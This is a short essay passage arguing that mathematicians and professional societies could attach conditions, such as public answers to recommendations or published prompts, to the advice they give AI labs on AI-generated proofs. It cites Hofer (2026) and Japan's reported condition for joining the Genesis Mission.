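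Mathematicians negotiate better when they can attach conditions to what they offer. In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, Hofer (2026) gives the example of Japan, which reportedly joined the Genesis Mission, an AI program of the US Department of Energy, "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area". Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, worries that officials who think AI can do all the mathematics will invite mathematicians in only after making the important decisions. Something similar happened in September, when OpenAI asked for advice on results it already had.

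The group's members haven't said that they attached any conditions to their advice. They could now tell labs that they will advise on a release only if the lab agrees to answer each recommendation in public. Professional societies could go further and ask their members to help assess an AI proof only after the lab has published its prompts. A few experts would ignore the request, as they would a boycott. But more would probably comply than with a boycott, because a specialist who wants to study a new proof would find this condition much easier to accept than a promise never to work with the company.
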